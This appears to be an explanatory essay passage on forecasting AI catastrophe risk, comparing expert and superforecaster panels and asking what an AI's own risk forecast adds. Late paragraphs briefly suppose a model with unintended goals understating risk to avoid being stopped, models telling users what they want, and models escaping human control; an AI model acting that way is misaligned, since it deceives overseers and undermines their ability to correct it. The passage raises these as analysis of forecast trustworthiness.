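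Nardo argues that a good technical forecaster could do well by extending a straight line on a graph, even when the result sounded like science fiction. But extending a line can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will react to a serious accident, and such events increasingly determine how AI will affect the world.

Nardo's evidence comes mainly from two scenarios that share an author, so it can't show how well AI specialists forecast politics in general. It also doesn't show that superforecasters would do better. Superforecasters have a long record on political questions, but most of those questions resolved within a year, and Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Whether a political forecast about AI comes true can depend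 on fine details. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

The experts' higher estimates of AI risk may partly reflect who agreed to take part in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Expertise and concern also often go together, because people who think AI is dangerous have a reason to study it.

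Forecasters can use both kinds of record by splitting the risk into parts. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extremely capable AI by some date, a 40% chance that governments then fail to respond well, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if both happen. The total risk is 2%. AI specialists have a relevant record on the first part, and political forecasters have one on something like the second. Nobody has a record on the third, because no AI has yet been capable enough. If the third figure is 1% instead of 10%, the total falls to 0.2%, however accurate the other two are.

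### What an AI's own forecast adds

AI systems have made public forecasts about AI, but nobody appears to have published a systematic set of their forecasts of AI catastrophe to compare with those of the human panels. The nearest examples are policy forecasts, such as those by FutureSearch and Preseen on a US-China treaty. Alexander says that AI forecasters, like humans, have underestimated the speed of technical progress. This is unsurprising, since they learn from what people have written and look up past frequencies. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, whose company competes with AI forecasters, argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and circumstances are changing.

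An AI's estimate of extinction risk may mostly repeat published human estimates. A model with access to the tournament's results can produce an answer of 3% just by picking a number between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. An AI can also copy a market price, but in that case the outcomes eventually show whether it added anything. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they all draw on the same surveys.

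Training after that stage can also change the answer. Companies train models to be helpful, measured and inoffensive, and a company might prefer a particular tone on whether AI will kill everyone. If a model's answer falls from 10% to 2% after this training, the drop could reflect better judgment or only a change in manner. A company could help outsiders tell which by publishing the answers from each stage of training, along with any instructions or examples about AI risk.

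There may also be a conflict of interest. The company that sells a model can gain if customers and regulators think AI is safe. The model itself might have a stake too, if training has given it goals that its developers didn't intend and that people would stop it from pursuing if they knew. A forecast of 1% risk doesn't help us tell whether a model is dangerous if a harmless model and a dangerous one would both give that forecast.

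A high estimate of AI risk isn't automatically more trustworthy than a low one. A model could give 30% because its training data included a lot of worried writing about AI, or because the user seemed to want that answer. Researchers can test for the user's influence by rewording the question and hiding the user's opinions. But they can't use a scoring rule to reward honesty, as they would on ordinary questions, because the outcome won't be known in time.

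An AI can still contribute arguments and evidence that people can check without trusting its probability estimate. For example, it could search thousands of safety reports for early signs that models are escaping human control, or point out an assumption that both schools share. It could also supply early indicators for a conditional tree, but people would still need an argument that doesn't rely on the AI's authority to decide how much each indicator should change the risk estimate.
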